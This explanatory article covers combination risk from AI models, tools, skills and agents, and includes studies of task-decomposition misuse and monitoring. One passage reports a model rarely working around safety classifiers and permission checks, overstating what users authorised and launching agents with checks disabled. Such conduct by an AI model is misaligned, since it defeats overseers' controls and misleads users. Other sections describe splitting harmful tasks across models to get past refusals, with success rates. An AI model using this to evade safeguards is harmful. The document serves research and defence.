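# Releasing powerful AI capabilities before the risks of combining them are understood

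## What is released and how others combine it

Combination risk is the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) components used together will cause harm that none of them would cause alone. A component is a released model, tool, skill or agent that people can combine with other things. Developers release components one at a time and mostly test them that way. Other people combine them afterwards, usually for ordinary purposes and without telling anyone. Developers therefore have to decide whether to release a component whose later combinations they do not control and often cannot see. Some people in the field favour releasing early and learning from use, while others would wait until they understand the hazards better.

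The uncertainty goes back to the first commercial language models. In June 2020 OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers. Nearly two years later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that such models' "risk profiles, potential applications, and wider effects on society remain poorly understood". The company had first designed its detection around the harms it expected, such as misleading political content, but then caught hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products. It had also capped the length of generated text to hinder propagandists, but a pilot study later showed that such caps had little effect on policy violations. These surprises came from one company's models, used through an interface that the company ran and monitored.

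### Models, tools, agents and skills

A model is a computer program that a developer produces by training. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program's output fits the training data. A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers train specialised scientific models on other data, such as weather measurements or protein sequences.

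Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. These developers can log requests, block them and close accounts. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it.

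On its own, a model only produces output. A tool is a function that lets it read, analyse or change something outside itself, such as by searching a database or sending an email. An agent is a model that calls tools over many steps, using each result to choose the next step. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in one company's expense forms.

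Developers connect many tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in November 2024. A programmer wraps one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server, and any agent that follows the standard can use them. Tool authors and model developers don't need to know about each other's work.

### Tests and safeguards before release

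Developers describe their checks in a system card, a published report on a released model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to about 210 pages and covers seven areas, including biological and chemical risk, hacking ability and the model's behaviour as an agent. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside evaluators examined versions with and without harmlessness training. Testing without that training shows what the model can do, and testing with it shows how much of that a member of the public could get. The testing included red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as a hostile user would. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported a similar mix of internal evaluation, internal red-teaming and external adversarial testing for the earlier Fable 5.

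A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder. OpenAI describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that scan traffic for signs of abuse, and later detection and disruption of those responsible. Safeguards can also differ between customers of the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

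Most of these measures act on what passes through the developer's own product, but a person can feed the text or code it produces into another program that has no such checks.

### Four kinds of combination

The simplest combination is one model with another. A history teacher asks one company's chatbot to describe a medieval market, then pastes the description into another company's video generator. No software connects the two products. The first company receives a request for a description and the second receives the finished text, so neither sees the whole combination. Developers also pair models themselves. Axios reported that Fable 5 handed certain high-risk requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic designed that pairing and ran both models, so it could observe and test them together.

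Joining a general model to a specialised scientific one usually takes some programming, typically done by a research group or a software company. A hydrologist might type a question about next week's rain into a language model, which cannot compute the forecast itself but sends a request to a weather-forecasting model and turns the resulting numbers into a paragraph. The forecasting model takes in grids of measurements and cannot read text. If the general model runs on its developer's servers, that developer can see the question and the numbers that come back. The developer of the forecasting model sees nothing if the group or company downloaded the weights.

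MCP made it common for an agent to have several tools or skills. An agent with a calendar tool and an email tool can find a free hour, write an invitation and send it, which neither tool can do alone. Users often set this up by listing MCP servers in a configuration file. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unsanctioned agents on their computers, locates these files in the user's profile folder for desktop and coding agents from several companies. Many agents also read a configuration file stored inside a software project, so a person who opens someone else's project may get tools that its author chose. The detector that the study evaluates reads only the profile folder and misses servers declared inside projects, so an employer looking for such combinations can overlook them. A developer that hosts its model can see the calls and results that pass through the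 model, but the author of a tool that runs on the user's machine may learn only that someone downloaded it.

Outsiders often connect AI models to other software before the developers do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on December 5, 2024. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025, and OpenAI did the same in August.

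Agents can also work with other agents. A traveller's agent might plan a trip and request a room from a hotel chain's agent, with each running on a different company's model. Two organisations assemble this combination, perhaps without agreeing on anything beyond a common protocol, and each model's developer sees only one side of the exchange. Within a single product, an agent may start other agents to handle parts of a job. The software then assembles part of the combination while it runs, and a developer that hosts all the agents can in principle see all of their exchanges.

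Developers' own reports on misuse show that each developer sees only part of it. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI noted that it was increasingly banning actors who appeared to use several models, and that it could not independently verify what they did off its platform. OpenAI credits Anthropic's published account of one influence operation with revealing a link to an actor whose earlier operation OpenAI had disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats that such people may use different models at different stages of their work. Anthropic scores the danger a misuser poses using activity on its own products together with outside and internal intelligence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that more sophisticated actors may choose open-weight or rival models to avoid being watched. Counts of misuse across several models are therefore likely to be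 too low, by an unknown amount.

### A survey of 177,000 agent tools

Stein's survey at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, provides the best measure of how many tools are available to combine. It covers tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected 73,338 candidates from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and removed duplicates and servers that no user had starred. A language model then checked that each remaining entry was a real server with clearly defined tools, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

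The same language model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked its work by labelling 100 tools each, and agreed with it 81% of the time. Stein estimated use from download counts in two public software libraries, which covered 3,854 of the servers.

| Type of tool | Example | Share of tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
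| Perception (reads data) | Searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses data or ideas) | Working through a biomedical research question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something outside the agent) | Editing a file or sending an email | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools made up 27% of downloads at the start of the period and 65% at the end. Most of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. These matter more for combination than single-purpose tools because an agent that controls a browser can reach almost any website without a dedicated tool. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in the collection and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools are for medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but some are for higher-stakes work in finance. The number of servers that can make payments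 rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The total number of tools grew about 36-fold between those two months, from roughly 4,900, and monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Stein found signs that AI helped write 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

The download figures count installations and don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Stein also counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it, so popular servers with many tools strongly affect the 65% figure. Private tools and remotely hosted servers are mostly missing, and developers trying things out probably account for more downloads than routine business use. The direction of the change is more certain than its exact size, because the share of action tools rose even further among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%.

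A larger gap for combination risk is that the survey counts components but does not record which ones people install together. Stein observes that some of the actions tools allow may be harmful individually and others only in combination, but download counts cannot be used to tell which are which. The 19,388 servers could form about 188 million pairs, more than any developer can test, even before anyone adds a third server or chooses among models.

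### Misuse and agents that exceed their instructions

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, but an agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted. Suppose an agent with calendar and email tools sends a confidential document to someone outside the company. If the user meant to leak the document, that is misuse. If the user asked only for a meeting invitation and the agent attached the document anyway, the agent exceeded its instructions. The log of tool calls could look almost the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Banning the account stops the first user but doesn't fix the second case, which requires narrower permissions for the agent or a monitor that catches the extra step.

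Prompt injection is a mixed case in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or message that someone else's agent will read. Stein groups it with misuse because a person intends the harm, although that person is not the agent's user.

Developers measure misuse separately from misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. Anthropic's tests found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to cooperate with human misuse, but less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and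 Anthropic judged that they served the user's task and no separate goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra also treats misuse and misalignment as two possible sources of harmful hacking.

The harm a model can do depends partly on its tools. A model that can only read and reason can mislead its user, but it cannot delete a database. Because the risk depends on a model's surroundings, some argue that safety is not a property of the model at all.

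### The decisions a developer faces

A developer with a new component has five decisions to make, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. What to test. The developer chooses which dangers to look for, in which version of the component, and together with which other models, tools or skills.

2. How to judge the results. A test score has to become a verdict on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Anthropic uses thresholds: it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, complains that such verdicts remain "a function of vibes", while granting that they are right most of the time.

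3. Whether to release or wait. Crossing a threshold need not stop a release. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical level for cybersecurity, strengthened its protections and released the model. Behind many such choices stands iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successive systems and using what is learned from each to make the next safer.

4. Who gets access. A developer can admit everyone, vetted users only, or a small first group that it widens in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Publishing the weights is the one choice it cannot take back.

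5. How to listen and correct. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that looks for misuse of Claude, investigates it, bans the accounts involved and helps to improve the company's defences. Developers can also learn from user reports, notices of a fault or hazard from people using the system. A user who has joined several companies' products may be the only person who has seen them fail together.

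## Why safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Components that are safe on their own can become unsafe when people combine them, so testing each one separately is not enough. The simplest example has only two skills and one rule.

### Two skills and one rule

Suppose a company forbids any agent that can both read private files and send data over the internet, because such an agent could leak documents. An employee installs a research skill that reads files but has no internet access, and later a second skill that contacts outside web services but cannot open files. A reviewer who checks each skill against the rule correctly passes both. But the agent that loads them can do whatever either skill can do, so it can read a private file and send its contents out, which breaks the rule.

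*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue that reviewers should check the whole set of installed skills. The paper gives the first skill the capability set {read} and the second {send}. The rule rejects any set that contains both capabilities, so it rejects the union {read, send}.

The example assumes that both skills run in one session, where the agent can use either freely. Wang and colleagues present this as a common worst case and don't claim that every product works that way. The rule also concerns only what the agent could do. Whether an agent with both skills ever leaks anything depends on what the model does and what its user asks for.

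### Spera's proof

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turned this pattern into a theorem. Spera describes a system by its capabilities and by rules under which some capabilities together enable another, a structure called a directed hypergraph. The system's closure is the set of capabilities it starts with, plus all those it can reach by applying every rule whose inputs are all present and repeating until nothing new appears. A system is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

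The theorem states that two safe systems can have an unsafe union. The proof uses three capabilities, *a*, *b* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule that *a* and *b* together enable *f*. A system with only *a* or only *b* reaches no other capability, but a system with both reaches *f*.

Two safe systems can form an unsafe whole only if some rule for gaining a capability requires more than one input. If every rule had a single input, any harmful capability the combined system could reach would lie at the end of a chain that starts in one of the two systems, and that system would already have been unsafe. If a rule has three inputs, three components can be safe in every pair but unsafe all together, so passing every pairwise test doesn't show that the whole is safe.

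Rules with several inputs are common in ordinary work. Spera found them in 42.6% of 900 recorded agent tasks from two public benchmarks. Most are presumably harmless, like Spera's example of a travel agent that can offer a discounted package only once it has a flight, a hotel and an insurance policy.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is old and that security researchers have studied the combining of privileges for decades. Wang and colleagues add that the theorem proves such failures are possible but does not predict how often they occur in real collections of skills. Spera also concludes that better component design cannot fix the problem, which goes too far. The company in the example could refuse every skill that sends data out, and no collection of the remaining skills could then break the rule, as long as those skills could not combine to send data out. This test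 still checks each component separately and protects the whole, but the company would lose every useful skill that needs the internet. The theorem shows only that it is not enough to use the weaker test of whether each component reaches the forbidden capability by itself.

A second theorem, more helpful to testers, is that every subset of a safe set is safe, because removing capabilities never enables anything new. Each unsafe set therefore contains at least one minimal unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe when any member is removed. A reviewer with a complete list of these minimal sets only has to check whether an installation contains any of them. For the file rule, the only one is {read, send}.

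Finding all the entries on that list is difficult. It requires knowing every rule and every forbidden outcome, and in a large system the list may be extremely long. Spera also states that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. That appears to be an error, since a program can quickly compute the closure of the set and then recompute it with each member removed in turn.

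### Systems that leak only when connected

Security researchers encountered a different form of the problem in the 1980s, while designing computers that hold both secret and public information. One definition of security, non-interference, requires the public outputs to stay the same when all the secret inputs are deleted. This definition makes sense only for deterministic systems, in which the inputs fix the outputs. For other systems, researchers proposed requiring that whatever a public user sees be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

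*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examined whether security properties survive when secure systems are joined. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report for the US Air Force that McCullough co-wrote, works through a case where a security property does not survive.

System A sends and receives any number of secret messages, gives a public "stop" signal, then publicly announces whether the number of secret messages was odd or even. A can send an extra secret message of its own at any time before stopping, so an observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about what came in. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of giving it.

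When the two systems are connected, A's secret messages and stop signal go to B, and B's secret messages go to A. Every message between them counts once in each tally. If no secret message arrives from outside, both systems announce the same word. If an outsider sends one secret message to A, the tallies differ by one, and so do the words announced. A public observer who sees different words knows that an outsider sent a secret message, which neither system would have revealed alone.

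Each system could add messages, which hid the secret. Connecting the systems removed that cover because each one counted the messages the other added. A reviewer who only compared lists of capabilities would miss the leak, because no pair of abilities in this example looks like one to forbid.

The result does not apply to non-interference as first defined, for deterministic systems, which still holds when such systems are connected. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so this exception seldom covers them. McCullough also found a stronger property, restrictiveness. If a restrictive system receives a secret input just before a public one, its public behaviour must be as if only the public input had arrived. System B fails this test because a secret message immediately before "stop" changes its answer. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting restrictive systems produces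 another restrictive system, as long as each can accept any input at any time.

How the parts are connected also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that connected systems preserve non-interference when there is no feedback, meaning that messages never loop back to an earlier system, and they gave a method for preserving it when there is. In *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997), they proved that another strong property is also preserved when systems are connected, but noted that a designer may have to settle for a weaker property because a desired component doesn't meet the strong one. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, showed that a weaker condition enforced by several working security tools can also fail when two systems that meet it run side by side.

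### What tests of one component can establish

Spera and McCullough deal with what can happen. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that mainly replays logs to judge changes to agents. Zhao, Xu and colleagues also study how far tests of a component alone constrain its probability of failure inside a larger system. They consider agents that share a state, such as a common memory, budget or set of tools.

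Standalone tests can estimate how often a component will fail in a combined system if three assumptions hold. First, the tester knows how often each shared state will occur in the combined system. Second, in any given state, the component fails as often in combination as it does alone. Third, the component reads only the shared state and its own private source of randomness. The estimate then differs from the true failure probability by at most the share of time the combined system spends in states the tests never covered.

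For example, suppose a component's tests cover states that make up 95% of the combined system's operation, and failures in those states add 2 percentage points to the component's overall failure probability. The component might never fail or always fail in the other 5%, so its overall failure probability is between 2% and 7%. This range would shrink to an exact figure if the tests covered every state, but we would learn very little from the tests if most states were new.

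A company that assembles its own agents may be able to estimate how often each state occurs. A developer releasing a component to the public usually can't, because the states depend on combinations other people haven't built yet. The assumption of unchanged behaviour is also hard to verify without running the combination.

How often components fail together depends on more than how often each one fails. If one agent fails 20% of the time and another fails 30% of the time in the same state, they could fail together anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time. Multiplying the rates gives 6%, but that assumes the failures are independent.

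Zhao and colleagues tested two copies of one agent working in relay. The first took up to seven steps in a sandbox, an enclosed test computer, and the second took up to eight more in the workspace the first had left. An action counted as harmful if it broke the sandbox's policy. The second agent did harm in 17.8% of runs when it started from a clean workspace, but in only 11.5% of runs in the relay. When it started from saved copies of the first agent's workspace, the rate was 11.8% to 11.9%. Testing the second agent from a clean workspace therefore overstated how often it did harm in the relay. But both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as would be expected if their violations were independent, perhaps because some tasks made violations more likely for both.

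The experiment used one family of fairly small open-weight models, so the factor of four may not hold for other models. The experiment still shows that standalone tests can err in either direction, and that multiplying separate failure rates can badly understate a joint risk.

### Counting the combinations

The obvious remedy is to test the combinations. Wang and colleagues worked with 651 skills that had each passed inspection. The table shows how many ways these skills can be combined, how long one machine would take to test every combination at one minute each, and how many combinations one more skill would add.

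| Skills combined | Combinations | Time at one test a minute | Added by one new skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 211,575 | 147 days | 651 |
| 3 | 45,770,725 | 87 years | 211,575 |
| 4 | 7,414,857,450 | about 14,100 years | 45,770,725 |

A thousand machines could test the triples in about a month, and the developer of a new skill needs to test only the combinations that include it. But testing each combination for one minute with one request would be very shallow. The result may also change with the model, the wording of the request and the order in which the agent uses the skills.

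Checking a rule about capabilities takes far less work than testing behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe each skill by eight capabilities that it either has or lacks, which allows at most 256 profiles. A program can merge the profiles of any set of installed skills and compare the result with the forbidden patterns, without running the skills. This check finds only dangers that someone has written down as a pattern.

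### Most software failures involve few factors

The settings and inputs of ordinary programs also combine in more ways than anyone can test. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) found that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If no fault needs more than a certain number of conditions, testing every combination of that size is as effective as testing every possible combination.

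*Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that a single value caused about 40% of one web server's failures, and a combination of two values caused another 30%. Together, single values and combinations of two or three accounted for almost 90%. NIST's *Our Research Program* reports that all or nearly all failures in thousands of failure reports involved at most six factors. Kuhn cautions in a LogiGear Magazine profile that interactions among more factors may exist.

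Testers also save effort by covering many combinations in each run. For example, two operating systems, two processors and two internet protocols make eight configurations, but four well-chosen ones include every pair of values (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009). Similarly, an agent with 20 skills installed contains 190 pairs of skills, so somewhat more than 1,100 such installations could in principle include all 211,575 pairs.

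A test that includes a pair of skills may still miss the harm they cause together, because the agent has to call both, perhaps in a particular order, before any harm shows. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo make their claim only for software whose behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events, and an agent's behaviour usually does.

The finding is even weaker when an adversary is looking for the rare bad combination. Failure reports mostly record problems people ran into, and a tester who wants a reliable product can reasonably concentrate on common cases, but an adversary needs only one case that the tests missed. If testing cleared 99.99% of the triples in the table, about 4,600 would remain uncleared. The adversary may also add a private script or an altered open-weight model that no tester had.

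Someone with a harmful goal can work out what it requires and look for the missing piece, which may take very few attempts. Defenders can do the same, starting from the outcomes they most want to prevent and listing what each would require. Testing small combinations is still worthwhile because it removes many of the easiest routes, but it cannot put an upper limit on what a determined person will find.

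### Isolation and permissions

Most combinations do no harm, and people often install skills in order to combine them. A strict rule against combining reading files with sending data would also stop an agent from emailing a report its user asked it to send. In Wang and colleagues' study, human reviewers confirmed as real risks only about one in five of the combinations that a scanner had flagged under rules of this kind. The theorems are therefore no reason to treat every untested combination as dangerous.

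They also allow for guarantees that come from the surrounding software. Wang and colleagues list sandboxes, limits on which internet addresses a skill may contact, narrower permissions and requests for the user's confirmation. In the first example, the company could run the file-reading skill in a session without internet access and the sending skill in another session without access to files. Neither session would then have both capabilities, which in Spera's terms keeps the two inputs of the dangerous rule apart. The guarantee fails if anything carries text from one session to the other, such as a shared memory or an employee who copies and pastes.

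Restricting which way information flows can protect a system even from a malicious component. Brackin and colleagues show that an untrusted program does not compromise secrecy in an otherwise restrictive system if it can receive information only from its own secrecy level or below, and send it only to its own level or above. Nobody has to inspect the program to know that secrecy is preserved. A skill confined this way could read private files and write private summaries, but could not email a summary to an outside client.

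Such controls need someone with authority over all the parts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. An organisation that governs the whole system can isolate any agent in it, but in the other two settings, failures can arise between agents, beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

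Deliberate misuse is a further difficulty because the person who wants the dangerous combination may also set the permissions. An employer can stop a file-reading skill from using the internet on its staff's computers. But someone who intends harm can install that skill and one with internet access on their own machine, then approve every request. The only remaining safeguards are those in the model and in any services that its developer or others still control.

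## Testing a model together with other models

Someone with access to two models can split a harmful task and give each model a different part, so that neither receives the whole. Researchers call this task decomposition. A developer that checks only whether its own model refuses harmful requests will miss this risk, because the model may never receive one.

### One model for the hard part, another for the harmful part

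Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), published in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper observes that many harmful tasks have a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is harmful but easy. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, can do the hard part and has no reason to refuse it. A weaker model with few safeguards can do the easy part and usually will. Given the whole task, the frontier model refuses and the weaker model fails, but someone who splits the task between them can complete it, much as combining the two skills in the earlier example allowed both reading and sending.

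In the paper's threat model, which defines what an attacker can do, the attacker has a set of models *M* and at most *N* turns. On each turn, the attacker reviews all the earlier prompts and outputs, chooses a model from *M* and sends it a new prompt. A test *r* scores an output 1 if it has the harmful property the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins if any output scores 1 within *N* turns. The attacker can therefore win without breaking a safeguard, because a well-guarded model doesn't have to produce anything harmful. If *M* contains only one model, the definition becomes the usual question of whether someone can misuse that model alone.

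An adversary who could already write the harmful output would trivially succeed by asking any model to copy it. The paper therefore considers adversaries who want to automate the work or who want output that people cannot produce unaided. Its experiments mostly concern automation.

A pair of models might also do better simply because splitting a task makes it easier. To check this, Jones and colleagues used two single-model baselines. In the first, one model attempted the whole task in a single request. In the second, the same model did every part of the split task.

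### Results for four kinds of task

The first kind of task was to write a working program containing a specified security flaw, with 300 cases drawn from 100 programming problems with three flaws each. The second was to produce a good-quality image of a nude adult in a described scene, with 100 scenes of each of three types. The third was to write hacking scripts, of which there were 130. The fourth was to write posts that would lower a simulated Twitter user's opinion of a politician, or the opinions of two such users at once. A person decided how to split the first two kinds of task, and the weaker model split the other two.

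The table shows how often each model or pair succeeded. The figures for models alone are the better of the available baselines.

| Task | Weaker model | Frontier model | Weaker alone | Frontier alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | Claude 3 Opus | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 31.3% |
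| Flawed code | Llama 2 13B | Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Images, everyday activities | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 4% | 0% | 14% |
| Images, unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |
| Images, yoga | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 | 12% | 1% | 54% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3 Opus | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
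| Manipulation, one user | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 68.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| Manipulation, two users | Mistral 7B | Claude 3 Opus | 25.3% | 0% | 33.7% |

The clearest result comes from combining Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus. Alone, Llama succeeded in at most 3.3% of the 300 code cases and Opus in none, but together they succeeded in 42.7%.

Some of the other gains are much weaker. Mixtral rose from 25.3% to 31.3% with Opus, but each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain the difference. When Jones and colleagues paired Mixtral with Claude 3 Haiku, a less capable model than Opus, it scored 24.3%, slightly lower than it scored alone. Mixtral and Mistral 7B also wrote flawed code about a quarter of the time on their own, so calling them "safe" is an overstatement.

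In the manipulation task with one user, splitting the task into parts helped more than adding a second model. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time in a single request and 68.0% when it did every part of the split task itself. Adding Opus raised this to 71.7%, an increase that was again within the margin of error. The second model made more difference when the posts had to work on two users at once.

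The refusal figures fit the explanation that one model provides the ability and the other the willingness. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly every request for a hacking script, while the Mistral models refused fewer than 1% and mostly failed for lack of skill. Pairs also tended to do better when their models were stronger. Four of the five weaker models did best at producing flawed code when paired with Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models in the experiment. Jones and colleagues expect the risk to grow as both the weaker and stronger models improve.

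### Weaknesses of the experiment

Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks. That made them cheap and specific, but somewhat less varied than tasks people would have written.

GPT-4 judged the code and scripts by reading them, not running them. Jones and colleagues thought it would be too expensive to have experts judge the 12,000 outputs of the flawed-code experiment, and some of the authors struggled to assess the code without a model's help. Occasional mistakes by the judge would distort the scores of both pairs and single models, so they are unlikely to have produced a rise from 3% to 43%. The absolute rates could still be quite inaccurate. The judging of the image results is more reliable, because the authors labelled the images by hand, in shuffled order, without knowing which models had made them.

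The manipulation results are the least convincing. GPT-4 both judged the posts and played the users, which it based on accounts run by a Russian disinformation operation. The experiment measures one model's predictions about fake people, which are poor evidence about real voters.

The researchers also made only weak attempts at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They acknowledge that better jailbreaks might beat the pairs on some tasks. They didn't compare the pairs with a person using a search engine, so the results don't show how much harm the pairs would add in practice.

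All of these models are now obsolete, and the percentages can't be applied to a current pair. The mechanism still applies wherever a model that complies with harmful requests is less capable than one that refuses them.

### Tests with newer models

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested newer models on harder questions. They wanted questions that a weak model could not answer, a well-guarded model would refuse, and a capable model without those safeguards could answer. Of 4,800 machine-written candidates in biology, 50 multiple-choice questions met all three conditions.

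GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. When a small open-weight model split the questions and sent the parts to GPT-5, the pair answered 45.3% correctly, or 50.6% with a better method of splitting. GPT-5's low direct score is mostly due to refusals, so it is fairer to compare the pair with the small model alone, which scored close to random guessing.

Splitting made the most difference for the best-guarded models. The most successful jailbreak scored only 18.7% with GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.7% when asked directly, and jailbreaks raised its score further than splitting did. When Brown and colleagues split questions that a model was willing to answer, its accuracy fell. The gain on refused questions therefore came from getting the strong model's help at all.

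The test has only 50 questions, so a different selection could easily move a score of 50% by about 7 points. The researchers also kept only questions that weak models, including the small model in the pair, had usually answered wrongly, which lowers the baseline. Answering multiple-choice biology questions correctly is also very different from doing anything dangerous.

The weaker model in a pair also keeps improving. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. A better open-weight model can do more with a frontier model's answers, but it also depends on them less. The gain from pairing the two could therefore shrink while the total danger rises, and a developer that reported only the gain would miss the increase in danger.

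### Measuring what harmless answers leak

If every answer looks harmless on its own, a tester needs a way to measure what the answers reveal together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much an adversary learns. Suppose an adversary's model assigns probability *p* to the correct answer to a harmful question before it consults the guarded model, and *q* afterwards. The leakage is *q* × log(*q*/*p*).

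For example, if the probability rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 with natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, also a ninefold increase, the leakage is only about 0.02. Multiplying by *q* keeps the measure small when the adversary still thinks the right answer is unlikely.

Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting questions into smaller ones, using 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that safety filters had flagged. Three small models acted as adversaries against larger models protected by filters. Splitting the questions leaked more information than a standard jailbreak and set off the filters less often. It also worked against a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge by further training.

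The paper also defines a guarantee, which a system meets if the expected leakage over *k* questions stays below a chosen limit for any questions and for any starting belief in an assumed set that the adversary might hold. If each answer leaks at most ε, then *k* answers leak at most *k*ε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another, which is zero in some cases. Even when that term is zero, using this bound to keep the total below 1 over 50 questions means allowing each answer only 0.02. That is about the leakage in the second example, where the adversary ended up less than 1% sure.

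Such strict limits also affect honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much an honest user can learn from a system that meets the guarantee. The bound is high only if what the user wants to know differs enough from the harmful knowledge, or if the answers would lead an adversary towards harmless conclusions. For example, an apprentice locksmith wants to know much the same things about a lock as a burglar does, so a system that withholds them from the burglar will also withhold them from the apprentice.

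The measure is more useful for testing than as a working safeguard. A tester can compare a model's answers before and after on a fixed set of questions. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to list the harmful questions in advance and make assumptions about what every adversary already knows. The experiments recorded a model's confidence in an answer, which may poorly predict what a person could do with that answer.

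### Monitoring conversations and accounts

A monitor that checks many requests together has more information than a filter that checks them one at a time. Brown and colleagues compared the two using AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

An off-the-shelf filter reached an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. Training it on examples of both raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Brown and colleagues then gave monitors a selection of the most suspicious requests from each user's history. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when a larger model was the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the smaller trained filter. All the detectors became much less precise when harmful requests made up a small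 share of an account's activity.

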